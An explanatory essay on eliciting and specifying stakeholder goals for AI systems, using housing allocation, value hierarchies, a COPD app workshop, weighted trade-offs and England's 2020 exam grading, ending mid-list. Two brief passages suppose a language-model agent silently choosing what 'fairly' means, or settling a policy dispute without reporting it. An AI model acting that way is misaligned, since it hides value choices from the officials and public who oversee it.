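# Specifying What Stakeholders Want from AI Systems, and Eliciting Goals from Organisations and Policymakers

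## What it means to specify what an AI system should do

Specifying an AI system's goal means stating what the system should do, precisely enough that its builders can build it and other people can check the result. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, and it draws on older work in software engineering, social-science measurement and public policy. Much of the difficulty comes from the people who set the goal. A ministry or a hospital board may have a general aim, such as fairness or patient autonomy, without having decided what that aim requires in a given case, and its members may disagree when asked. Part of the work is therefore elicitation, which means drawing out what people want through questions, examples, choices or discussion.

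### A city that wants to allocate housing help fairly

A hypothetical city has 200 subsidised flats to give out and 1,000 households applying for them. The council resolves that the housing department should use AI to "allocate housing help fairly". A developer could satisfy that instruction with a lottery, a queue ordered by waiting time, or quotas for particular groups. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) lists all three among the methods societies have used to share out scarce goods.

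Das is more interested in rules that depend on a person's welfare before and after the help arrives, because there AI can contribute predictions. Suppose the city measures welfare as the chance that a household will have a stable home a year from now, and compares three applicants (the figures are invented):

| Applicant | Chance without a flat | Chance with a flat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who has slept rough for ten years | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
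| Family evicted after a job loss | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| Student between tenancies | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

Under a rule of greatest need, the flat goes to the man, whose chance without it is lowest. Under a rule of best outcome it goes to the student, and under a rule of greatest gain it goes to the family. Das observes that homelessness services in most of the United States allocate mainly by need, battlefield triage goes by gain, and some selective schools go by outcome, admitting the pupils who will end up strongest. Das holds that none of these rules is best everywhere. Transplant services commonly treat the sickest patients first, even where treating others earlier might improve health more overall, because the alternative leaves people feeling that society could abandon them.

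If the council settles on need, the department still has to decide how strictly need should count. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules that public agencies use. A hierarchical rule serves everyone in the top category before the next category gets anything. A weighted rule gives each category a fixed share of the budget. Suppose 150 of the city's households are in high need, 250 in medium need and 600 in low need. Under the hierarchical rule, all 150 high-need households get a flat, the medium-need households have a 20% chance at the remaining 50, and the low-need households have no chance. If the city instead reserves half the flats for high need, 30% for medium and 20% for low, the chances are 67%, 24% and 7%.

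The choice of rule also affects groups that are not named in it. Suppose 100 of the applicants are single parents, with 30 in high need, 30 in medium and 40 in low. The hierarchical rule houses 36% of them and 18% of everyone else, while the weighted rule houses 30% and 19%. With only 100 flats, the hierarchical rule houses 20% of single parents and 9% of the others, so the ratio between the two rates increases, while under the weighted rule it stays the same. Moon and Guha show that under a hierarchical rule the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources become scarce, even though everyone within a category has an equal chance.

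### From a value to a number

The council, the department and the developer all influence these choices, and the applicants are affected by them. All are stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who commissions, builds, uses or is affected by an AI system. Technical standards define the term broadly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite a standard whose example for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. They add that organisations still have few systematic methods for involving such people.

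A value is something people consider worth pursuing or protecting, such as fairness. A norm is a rule of conduct for respecting a value in a given setting, for instance that households in greater need come first. A requirement is a condition the system must meet, stated precisely enough to check, such as "no household receives a flat while another of the same size with a higher need score is waiting". A specification is the full statement of what the system should do, and designers can work from a value to a specification using methods such as value hierarchies.

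People who share a value tend to disagree about the norms for applying it. *What Do We Want From AI?*, a 2026 essay by John P. Nelson in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens in which over 90% supported equal access to civil rights and over 80% supported economic opportunity. Yet Americans who favour fairness disagree vehemently about affirmative action. A city that asked its residents only about values would therefore get very little guidance on what an AI system should do.

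The requirement above relies on a need score, but need is a construct, which means nobody can observe it directly. The system has to use a proxy, something observable that people measure in its place. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) describes the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American communities have used to turn answers about housing history, disability and similar matters into a score from 0 to 17, with cut-offs for priority. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) trace many unfair outcomes to a mismatch between a construct and its proxy. In one of their examples, hospitals and insurers tried to find the patients with the greatest care needs by using models that predicted the cost of care. Patients with poor access to care had lower costs at the same level of need, and in one such model only 18% of the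 patients selected for extra help were Black. A housing score built from shelter records would have a similar flaw because it would miss families who sleep in cars or on relatives' floors.

Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish disputes about how to measure a shared idea of fairness from disputes about which idea to adopt, and this matters for elicitation. Whether the VI-SPDAT captures vulnerability is an empirical question that a better questionnaire might settle, but evidence alone can't decide if the most vulnerable should come first, because that depends on values. They argue that people should debate questions about values openly, because the stakeholders most likely to be affected have trouble accessing these questions once they are hidden in mathematics.

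If the department decides to train a predictive model, it will need a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff, finds personability hard to measure and ends up predicting sales figures. The city might predict entry to a shelter within two years or a missed rent payment, and these targets would favour different applicants. It also has to decide whose outcomes to predict, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats as part of the same translation from policy to data. A bad choice can be hard to detect afterwards. Passi and Barocas warn that when the training and test data contain the same errors, the usual performance figures show how well the model predicts the recorded label, which may itself be wrong.

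To allocate flats using predictions, the system needs an objective function, the formula whose value it must make as high or as low as possible. Write *p*₁ for a household's chance of a stable home with a flat and *p*₀ for its chance without one. Under the rule of greatest gain, the system chooses the 200 households with the largest sum of *p*₁ − *p*₀. Under the rule of greatest need, it ignores *p*₁ and chooses the 200 with the smallest sum of *p*₀. The council's argument about fairness is now about whether *p*₁ belongs in the formula, and most councillors would never see it in that form. Specialists do not reliably raise the issue either. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises work in that field for treating predictions of risk as if they settled who should get help, and for skipping the questions of what counts as harm and which risks matter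 most.

### Whose goal, and agreement on what

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, treat the use of AI as delegation from a principal to an agent. To get the result she wants, the principal must work out what her goal is, convey it to the system, and have the system carry it out correctly. They give an example of each step failing. A developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also polarises users, because he defined his goal too narrowly. A man asks his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., meaning his brother Jonathan, but wakes his boss because he did not convey his goal clearly. A programmer removes race from the data for a hiring model, but the implementation fails because the model infers race from names and addresses. Korinek and Balwit concede that the steps overlap in practice.

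The first step is harder for the city than the scheme suggests. Korinek and Balwit use the word "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and mention only in a footnote that these may be different parties. In the housing case, the council sets the aim, the department runs the system and a contractor builds it, so there may be no single goal to work out until the three have negotiated one.

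Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between direct and social alignment, which differ in whose goals count. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on others. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with society's and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two diverge when there are externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. For example, if the housing department wants above all to report a shorter waiting list, a system that favours households that are quick to place is directly aligned, even though the man who has slept rough for ten years waits longer for a home.

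Society's goals are harder to establish than a department's. One councillor might rank need first, then gain, then a lottery; a second might rank gain first, then a lottery, then need; and a third might rank a lottery first, then need, then gain. In pairwise votes need beats gain, gain beats the lottery, and the lottery beats need, so the council has no consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed such cycles in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no general method of combining people's rankings avoids this problem unless one person dictates the outcome. Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement, counting a system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings on which people broadly agree, even if those rankings leave many pairs of options unordered.

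That standard would rule out a system that gave flats to councillors' friends. It would not help the city choose between need, gain and chance, because its residents have no agreed ranking of the three that a system could contradict. Korinek and Balwit assign such conflicts to governance, which here means the council, and the council has already failed to decide.

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of alignment between a user and an AI system. Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should produce, process alignment is agreement on how it should do so, and evaluation alignment means that the user can verify and understand the result. If a user types "Write a TODO app", a coding assistant might first describe the app it intends to write, then name the libraries it will use, and finally run the code where the user can try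 it. In the housing department, officials would confirm how the system interprets "fairly", decide which records it may consult, and receive reasons for each refusal, which a caseworker could check against the file.

The user and the system need not agree on the specification before work starts. For a small app, it may be quicker to produce a draft and correct it. Where actions are costly or hard to undo, Terry and colleagues want the user to confirm the system's interpretation beforehand. Housing is such a case, since the city cannot easily take a flat back from a family. Their scheme assumes one user and one system, but they briefly consider teams and suggest that the members would also have to agree among themselves, possibly with the AI's help. Reaching that agreement would be most of the work for a city council.

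### Predictive models and language-model agents

A predictive model takes in a record and returns a number, and its developers must choose a target variable before they can train it. They may choose carelessly, but an auditor with access to the project can find out what they chose. An agent built on a language model carries out tasks from written instructions, and it will start work on "allocate housing help fairly" without anyone having to say what that means.

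*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from an instruction, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. The paper found that models handled many unstated requirements inconsistently, although developers may assume that a model will at least treat them the same way every time.

In May 2022, Korinek and Balwit thought AI systems would probably be unable to resolve ambiguities by common sense. Developers now rely on them to do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the rules the company sets for its models' behaviour, says agents are expected to fill in missing details while taking care over real-world side effects. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives priority to the company, then the developer who builds on the model, then the user. This order doesn't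 settle what "fairly" means when neither the council nor the department has chosen a meaning, so the agent will choose one itself unless it stops to ask. Researchers have begun to test whether agents stop to ask.

Written instructions do not get rid of proxies either. An agent that ranks 1,000 households will probably read the same questionnaire scores and shelter records as the predictive model. The instructions are easier to change, since a new sentence can take effect at once, while a new target variable means training a new model. This helps with general-purpose systems, whose objectives are hard to fix at the outset. Ziosi and colleagues point out that current standards call for organisations to set objectives early and keep revising them, and that nobody has settled how to do both.

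How well people can state such goals, and how much AI can help them, are partly empirical questions, and different kinds of evidence can establish different things. Design methods show that a value can be turned into a testable requirement, but not that stakeholders would accept the result. Policy arguments and case histories can explain why officials might leave an aim vague, but they seldom isolate the cause. Interviews and field studies record what happened in particular organisations, with little indication of how common it is. Researchers can also infer priorities from past decisions, though the goals that would explain those decisions may not be goals anyone held. Mass consultations report what many people say they prefer, but the results depend on who took part and how the organisers worded the questions. Controlled experiments can show that an AI tool changed what participants wrote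 or chose, but only on the tasks the experimenters set. In tests with scripted stakeholders, researchers write down a person's needs in advance and count how many an AI interviewer uncovers. These tests give the clearest scores, but a scripted stakeholder, unlike the city council, already has a settled answer to every question.

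## Turning a value into a requirement that can be tested

Value Sensitive Design is a method for taking account of human values while designing a technology. Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing it for human-computer interaction in the 1980s. Many related methods now exist, and *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) groups them under that name. Users of Value Sensitive Design carry out a conceptual investigation to identify the stakeholders and the values that matter, an empirical one to learn what those people experience and prioritise, and a technical one to find which design choices help or hinder the values. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. In the housing case, a caseworker is a direct stakeholder, while an applicant who never sees the software is an indirect one.

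These investigations can leave a team with a list of values but no instructions for a developer. In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the value hierarchy as a way to turn values into instructions.

### From animal welfare to square centimetres

A value hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. The designers of battery cages worked mainly for economic efficiency, and their requirements concerned eggs per hen and feed per egg. When European governments wanted to protect animal welfare as well, they turned to ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings. Their account of what hens need led to the norms that a hen should have enough living space, a nest, somewhere to scratch and dust-bathe, and a perch. The Delft Design for Values Institute's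 *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on one of his lectures, gives the requirements for living space as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a cage at least 40 cm high over at least 65% of its area.

An inspector can check those figures with a tape measure, but whether they are adequate is open to doubt. A sheet of A4 paper covers 624 cm², and many people would deny that a hen with less floor than that has enough living space.

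Van de Poel calls the step downwards specification. It adds content from the particular setting, so it takes knowledge of hens and cages as well as of ethics. It is not a deduction, because the words "enough living space" don't imply 450 rather than 750. The relation going up is "for the sake of", and it runs only one way. The cage has a nest for the sake of the hen's welfare. Designers can use this relation to examine an existing system by asking what a requirement is for. A housing department that predicts missed rent payments might find that it does so for the sake of landlords' income, when the council wanted households to have stable homes.

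*Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), an unsigned online summary of van de Poel's chapter, gives two conditions for an adequate specification. Each norm must be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together must be sufficient to do the value justice. "Hens should lay more eggs" fails the first condition as a norm for welfare. A rule about floor space alone would fail the second, because a roomy cage with no nest or perch could satisfy the rule. Several specifications may meet both conditions.

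Before specifying a value, a team has to decide what it means, a step Van de Poel calls conceptualisation. His example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a time. If it means control, patients need an interface where they can decide who sees what and change their minds later, and a database that keeps track of their decisions. A third view is that information should flow only where it is appropriate to the setting, so that a doctor may see a diagnosis but an employer may not. The developers must then establish what is expected in that setting before building those expectations into the app. The Delft Design for Values Institute report proposes adding conceptualisation to the diagram as a fourth level, and the hen example suggests why this level is needed. If welfare means meeting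 natural needs, the hens should have nests and perches. If it means how a hen feels, the designer might start from signs of stress and end up with a different cage.

After stakeholders have expressed their values, someone still has to judge which ones should count. Van de Poel points out that some people find it important to treat those of another race differently, which does not make discrimination a moral value. He wants designers to examine the values people express, but suggests that the choice of which ones count be made through collective deliberation rather than by designers or their clients alone.

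### Value-based Engineering and IEEE 7000

Companies that work by fixed processes need to know who does what and when, and Value-based Engineering is a method that tries to specify this. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, by Spiekermann and Winkler, describes the method, which developed alongside a project that the engineers' association IEEE started in 2016 and that led to the standard IEEE 7000-2021. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the project and wrote its first drafts, so the paper is an insider's account. Its running example is a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly.

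The company begins by writing a concept of operation, an outline of what the system will do, whose data it will use and which outside services it will depend on. The outside services matter because patients will blame the start-up if its cloud provider leaks their records. The company then lists the direct and indirect stakeholders. The start-up listed 20, including elderly people without internet access, students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam, and young doctors with too little reputation to earn a good rating. Spiekermann and Winkler want those who speak for these groups to include critics of the system and organisations that represent minorities. The team also describes each setting in which people will use the system, with the data that flows through it.

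The stakeholders' representatives then answer three questions, each from a different tradition in ethics. They list every good and bad consequence they can imagine, consider how widespread use of the system would affect people's character, and say which of the values they have named matter so much that they would want a universal law to protect them. The method also calls for a fourth question, from the ethical tradition of the region where the company will sell the system, but the start-up used only the first three.

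Its business plan had mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The representatives came up with 253 positive effects and 214 negative ones. Most of these came from the question about consequences, while the question about character produced the most original ideas, for instance that doctors who rate one another might become competitive and dishonest. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) also concludes from an empirical study that different ethical theories lead people to look at a technology in different ways. In the start-up's case, asking widely turned up far more ideas than the business plan contained, but a longer list is not necessarily a better guide to what the system should do.

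A "value expert" spent several days sorting the 467 effects into 14 core values. When one representative worried that patients might lie on a video call to get a quick sick note, and used the word "accountability", the expert also recorded honesty because the remark implied it. Core values are those that representatives repeatedly describe as relevant, so their ranking depends partly on repetition. It also depends on the question about universal laws. The company then decides which values will shape its business mission and whether to keep investing. Counting repetitions can underrate a serious harm that only one small group can see, because it will come up only once.

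By the design phase, the company has a written concept of operation, a list of stakeholders, descriptions of the settings and a ranked set of values. It now adds technical and organisational measures meant to protect those values, using either quick design cycles where the risk is low or a slower risk assessment with more documentation and stakeholder involvement. The start-up's chief executive cared about equality, which the team took to mean, among other things, that uninsured patients should not get worse care. One possible measure was to keep a patient's insurance status off the doctor's screen. A tester can confirm that by looking at the screen, but would need other evidence to find out whether uninsured patients receive equal care.

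### Six people and a lung-disease app

Value hierarchies come with little practical advice on how to get a group to fill one in. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, designed a pair of workshops to do this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They worked on Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose flare-ups can put patients in hospital. Aerial estimates the risk of a flare-up from a 12-item questionnaire and readings of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice that ranges from breathing exercises to contacting a healthcare professional immediately.

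The researchers interviewed a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, and turned their dilemmas into three short illustrated stories about responsibility. They tried out the first workshop on three people from their own institute. For each story, the participants wrote down what the app should do and why, and then discussed their answers. "A COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough", one said. They argued about whether the app should consider smoking. Smokers might hide the habit if they felt judged, but an app that ignored it would treat the symptoms and not the cause. Participants found it hard to name values outright. The facilitator and the researchers did much of the naming, which produced ten values, including patient autonomy, privacy and fairness.

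For the second workshop, the researchers chose three of the ten: autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used published literature to break each one into "contributors", measurable factors that raise or lower it. Contributors to well-being included pain and stress. The researchers took autonomy to mean a patient's say in choosing among the available treatments. Its contributors included how much the patient knows about the illness, what decisions the patient can make, and how closely the patient follows the prescribed therapy.

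This time the participants were a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. In a session planned for two and a half hours, each of them picked contributors from a set of cards, and the group agreed on three. They placed these along an arrow on a gameboard, leaving wider gaps where one mattered much more than the next. Each contributor had a five-point scale, and the group laid coloured chips on every point to show which advice they would accept there: care at home without medication, medication, or contacting a professional that day. They could use more than one colour per point. Then they considered combinations and exceptions, such as a pandemic.

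The scale for following therapy brought autonomy into the design. Participants in an earlier pilot said that moderate pain normally calls for medication, but that a patient who takes none of their prescribed medicine should see a doctor, who could explain why it matters and find out what is stopping them. A developer could program that rule. The group in the main workshop also added shortness of breath as a contributor, because pain is a less typical symptom of COPD. They had no scale for it, so they used the one for urgency. Ziegfeld and colleagues report that lifestyle was the third choice, but later in the paper they say the group left it out because it overlapped with following therapy.

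When contributors pointed to different advice, the group wanted the app to give the most cautious advice. Under this rule the gaps on the arrow make no difference, because a single alarming score determines the advice however low its contributor ranks. The rule also sends more people to the doctor as the list of contributors grows. If each contributor alone would send 10% of patients, independently of the others, the app sends 27% with three contributors and 65% with ten. Pressure on healthcare was one of the three values under discussion, yet the participants refused to let staff shortages affect the advice. They also assumed that shortages are uncommon for COPD, and might have answered differently if they hadn't.

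The workshops show that a few people can turn "autonomy" into explicit rules in an afternoon, though another group of three might well set different rules. Ziegfeld and colleagues recruited the second group through their own networks and call for replications with more representative participants.

### An indicator, a threshold and a test

A chip on a gameboard records which advice people would accept. To find out whether the finished app respects autonomy, somebody has to choose an indicator (what to measure), a threshold (how much is enough) and a test (how to collect the evidence). The worked example below uses invented figures, and nobody has run it on Aerial.

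The requirement starts from the points on the scales where a group laid more than one colour of chip, because the patient can have a real say there. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, derives three requirements from autonomy: show the available options, give information about the competing ones, and set out the pros and cons. For the COPD app, these combine into one requirement: "When more than one treatment is acceptable for a patient's readings, the app shows all of them, with a benefit and a drawback of each, before the patient chooses."

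The simplest indicator is the share of such cases in which the app shows the full list. The threshold is 100%, so one missing option means failure. To test this, an engineer enters 500 sets of made-up readings for which at least two treatments are acceptable, and compares each screen with the workshop record. The test takes little effort, an outsider can repeat it, and a team short of time may be tempted to stop there.

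An indicator has content validity if it covers all the parts of what it is supposed to measure. This indicator covers very little of autonomy. The workshop took autonomy to include knowledge of the illness and its treatment, but a patient can look at three options on a screen without understanding any of them. A second indicator might be the share of patients who can name each option and one of its drawbacks after using the app, with a threshold of 80%.

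This test needs enough real patients to give a precise result. If 51 out of 60 succeed, the sample's success rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 92%, by a standard calculation of sampling error. With 300 patients and the same 85%, the range narrows to roughly 81% to 89%. The requirement should state whether the sample's rate or the bottom of the range has to pass 80%, because otherwise a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the same result meets it.

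Construct validity is the extent to which an indicator measures the value it is meant to measure. (Many specialists count content validity as one part of this.) The team can check it by predicting how the scores would behave if the indicator did measure the value. Patients who tell an interviewer that the decision was theirs should score higher than patients who felt pushed. The scores should not simply follow reading ability, because the indicator would then be measuring literacy. And if designers tamper with the choice, the score should fall. Suppose they make a second version of the app that ticks "medication" in advance. The share of patients who choose medication rises from 45% to 80%, while the share who can name the options barely changes, from 84% to 83%. The indicator measures what patients know but does not detect that the app steered their choice. To detect steering, the team could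 measure how far patients' choices shift when the ticked option changes.

Two measures from the workshop look doubtful by the same standards. One judges patients' say in treatment by whether they follow therapy. A patient who declines a drug after weighing its side effects scores badly on this measure even though she has exercised her say, while a patient who takes every pill without being told what it does scores well. The other measure is the urgency scale. Participants thought its labels fitted shortness of breath, which is some evidence of content validity, but someone who is breathless every day may be in no more urgent need than usual.

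*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for this stage. An organisation lists what matters to its stakeholders, defines each item as a construct, and links the construct to candidate indicators. It also notes which evidence can come from a model's outputs and which must be collected where people use the system. In the paper's example, a rail operator wants software to rank job applicants. The ranking may sway recruiters simply by putting some applications first, which no measure of the model alone would reveal. For the COPD app, the 500 made-up cases provide evidence from outputs, but testing understanding and steering requires patients. Holmes and colleagues would let language models extract requirements from policies and logs, but they think informal workarounds and time pressure are usually discovered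 only by talking to staff.

They offer a procedure and an example, but no results from an organisation that used the procedure. The wider field has not progressed much further. Van de Poel recommends testing prototypes in both intended and unintended uses, but concludes that there are currently no good methods for checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended.

### When two requirements conflict

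A lighter car uses less fuel but has less room for airbags, so sustainability conflicts with safety, and it helps designers to find this conflict early. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a method in which developers write scenarios where values clash and use them to refine the value hierarchy and the limits of the car's autonomy before anyone drives it.

A team can settle a conflict between values by scoring each design on each value, multiplying each score by that value's weight and adding the results. Suppose the developers of the COPD app have two versions. Version A analyses readings on the patient's phone, which is slow. Version B sends the raw readings to an outside company and replies almost at once. The team scores both versions from 0 to 100 on privacy and on speed. It thinks privacy matters more, so it gives privacy a weight of 0.6 and speed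 a weight of 0.4.

| Version | Privacy | Speed | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: analysis on the phone | 90 | 40 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 |
| B: raw readings sent out | 60 | 95 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 95 = 74 |

Version B wins because its 55 extra points of speed add 22 to the weighted sum, while its 30 fewer points of privacy subtract only 18. Under these weights, 1.5 points of speed make up for the loss of one point of privacy, and probably nobody asked the patients whether they would accept that trade. Raising the weight on privacy to 0.65 puts A ahead by 72.5 to 72.25. But if the engineers then improve B's speed to 100, it scores 74 and wins again, although its treatment of patients' data hasn't changed.

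Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a helpful answer should not make up for a violation of privacy, and that some objectives should be hard constraints, which a system must satisfy before it compares anything else. They accept weighted sums where the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable and can legitimately be traded off against each other. Speed and battery life would probably meet these conditions.

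A hard limit of 80 for privacy rules out version B, no matter how fast it is. The limit needs justifying too, since a design that scores 79 fails and one that scores 80 passes. Limits can also rule out every option, as happens here if the team requires 80 for speed as well. Zhou and colleagues add that a constraint may apply in one context and not in another, so somebody has to decide when it applies. For example, a patient who has stopped breathing properly might reasonably want the fast version even though it fails the privacy limit.

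The remaining approach is to change the problem. Van de Poel distinguishes looking for a new design from specifying the value differently. A new version C might do most of the analysis on the phone and send out only a risk score with no name attached. If it scores 85 on both values, it passes both limits. Alternatively, the team could decide that privacy means control, and let patients choose whether to send their readings. This respects privacy on one serious understanding of it, but redefining a value also lets the team avoid any conflict it finds inconvenient. Van de Poel allows only adequate specifications, so the two conditions from the hen example apply again. Consent buried in a long form, for example, would not be an appropriate response to privacy as control.

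Conflicts between people call for somewhat different methods. In the Value Sensitive Design method called value dams and flows, designers should normally include features that most stakeholders want (flows) and avoid features that some of them strongly oppose (dams). Negotiation is another option, though Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect people who are marginalised or not yet born. He also suggests looking for requirements that people can agree on even if their reasons differ. A doctor and a patient may both want the full list of treatments on the screen, the doctor because informed patients follow their therapy and the patient because it is his body. All of these methods make the trade-off explicit, which politicians often prefer to avoid.

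### Judgement at every step

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still object that the final number is arbitrary. Each step down the hierarchy required a judgement, and a different team could have judged differently without being wrong. The autonomy example involves at least four such judgements.

| Step | Choice in the illustration | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of autonomy | A say among acceptable treatments | Freedom to ignore the app altogether |
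| Norm | Patients should know their options | Patients should get one clear recommendation, with reasons |
| Indicator | They can name each option and a drawback | They report that the decision was theirs |
| Threshold | 80% of patients | 80% in every age group |

Van de Poel concedes the point about judgement, but replies that the hierarchy records the choices so that other people can contest them. In his lecture, he suggested that stakeholders could each draw up a hierarchy and compare them to find where they disagree. If two people differ only in the last row of the table, their disagreement is small and data on older patients might resolve it, whereas a difference in the first row is a dispute about values. He distinguishes disputes about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means and how to specify it, because they may need different remedies.

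The reply is a good answer to the charge that engineers covertly build in their own values, if the record is complete and someone outside the team can read it and get an answer. The COPD workshops partly meet that standard. Ziegfeld and colleagues published the gameboard and explained why they chose three of the ten values. But they took the contributors from the literature, and the participants, who could add cards, never debated whether following therapy belongs under autonomy. A record also doesn't give anyone the authority to choose between two hierarchies that both pass the tests of adequacy.

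*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, examines gaps in existing methods. It finds that Value Sensitive Design is effective at eliciting values but has no concrete mechanism for turning them into system properties, and that value dams and flows pool people's responses without regard to differences in power. Software quality standards do define properties, such as security and usability, but don't always make clear which values these serve. For example, a simpler interface may score well on usability and still shut out people who relied on the information it removed.

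They derive five requirements for better methods. Such methods should capture values at the level of cultures, organisations and individuals; represent each value explicitly and link it to design decisions and outcomes; help people negotiate trade-offs; judge a system by how it behaves; and let stakeholders revise all of this after the system is in use. They leave how to build a system that meets all five, and the tools needed to do so, to future work. Similarly, Ziegfeld and colleagues do not yet know what form a workshop's output should take for a mathematical model to use it.

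Revision after launch may be the hardest of the five to organise. Ziegfeld and colleagues expect that a patient whom the app advises to manage at home might feel more independent at first but unsupported and overwhelmed after some months, so a test on launch day would record a success for autonomy. Van de Poel adds that values can change in importance or meaning while a product is in use. He knows of few good examples of a team that handled several values throughout a design and then systematically evaluated the result.

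## Why policymakers leave their aims unstated

The methods for turning values into requirements assume that somebody is willing to say what a system is for, but in government a policy may survive because nobody has stated its aims. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that machine learning forces people to make objectives explicit and so may expose trade-offs that were previously hidden.

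### Compromises that depend on silence

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that many policies are compromises between people who want different things. Such a compromise can hold because nobody has to say which aim comes first. But a machine-learning system needs a precise objective, so anyone who automates the policy has to choose between the aims, which reopens the dispute that the compromise had avoided.

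One of her examples is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic. Some ministers may want to save jobs and others to get the money back, yet they can all agree that any firm whose sales have halved may apply. Suppose the money runs short and an algorithm has to choose between a restaurant chain with 200 staff and a 60% chance of repaying, and a software firm with 20 staff and a 95% chance (the figures are invented). It would choose the chain if the objective is to save jobs, and the software firm if the objective is repayment. If both count, someone has to decide how many jobs are worth a percentage point of repayment, a decision the ministers avoided by agreeing only on who may apply.

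Automation needs an objective only when a system has to rank people or learn from data. A program that only checks whether a firm's sales have halved doesn't need one, and it leaves the compromise intact. Coyle also exempts cases where the people who run a system and the people it affects want the same thing, as when a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud. If a government hands the task to a language-model agent, the dispute may never reopen, because the agent can settle it without reporting it.

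In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom criticised the textbook advice that administrators should rank their values and then find the policy that serves them best. He thought hardly anyone could do this for a complicated problem. Citizens and politicians disagree about values, and officials often can't rank even their own in the abstract, because how much they care about low inflation, for example, depends on how many jobs would be lost to achieve it. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and pick the one they prefer. Vague aims also help people agree, since they can support the same policy for different reasons. In one of Lindblom's examples, American liberals and conservatives both supported wider old-age insurance, the liberals to strengthen federal welfare programmes and the conservatives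 to weaken union demands for private pensions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this idea in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who hold different theories of law often agree on how to decide a case, and Sunstein thinks they are right not to state their theories, partly because the losing side then loses only the case and doesn't have its wider beliefs rejected. Similarly, Coyle says that people who think prison is for retribution may accept the same sentencing guidelines as people who think it is for rehabilitation. Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle such as equality but not on what it requires.

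A developer can program a sentencing guideline as written because the parties agreed on the rule. But the hypothetical council that wants AI to "allocate housing help fairly" has agreed only on the word "fairly", so someone must choose a rule before a developer can program it.

Lindblom and Coyle also give different reasons for officials' silence, and the reason affects how to elicit their aims. In Coyle's account, politicians may know what they want but keep quiet to preserve an alliance. A skilled interviewer might discover their aims, but publishing them could break the alliance. In Lindblom's account, an official has no ranking of aims to reveal until he faces a concrete choice, so it would be more useful to show him two policies and ask which he prefers.

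### Exam grades in England, 2020

Coyle's main example is the algorithm that replaced school exams in England during the pandemic. In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's GCSEs, taken at 16, and A levels, taken at 18 and used to decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce more than five million grades without exams. Coyle writes that the policy was meant to prevent grade inflation, and that nobody had stated this aim publicly beforehand.

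The regulator's own account, Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), contradicts her on that point. On 23 March, the Education Secretary told Parliament that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years. On 31 March, he formally directed Ofqual to ensure this as far as possible. Ofqual then held a public consultation on five aims for the adjustment of teachers' grades:

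- to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams
- to use a common approach for as many students as possible
- to protect students from systematic advantage or disadvantage
- to use a method that exam boards could deliver consistently and on time
- to use a method that was transparent and easy to explain, where possible

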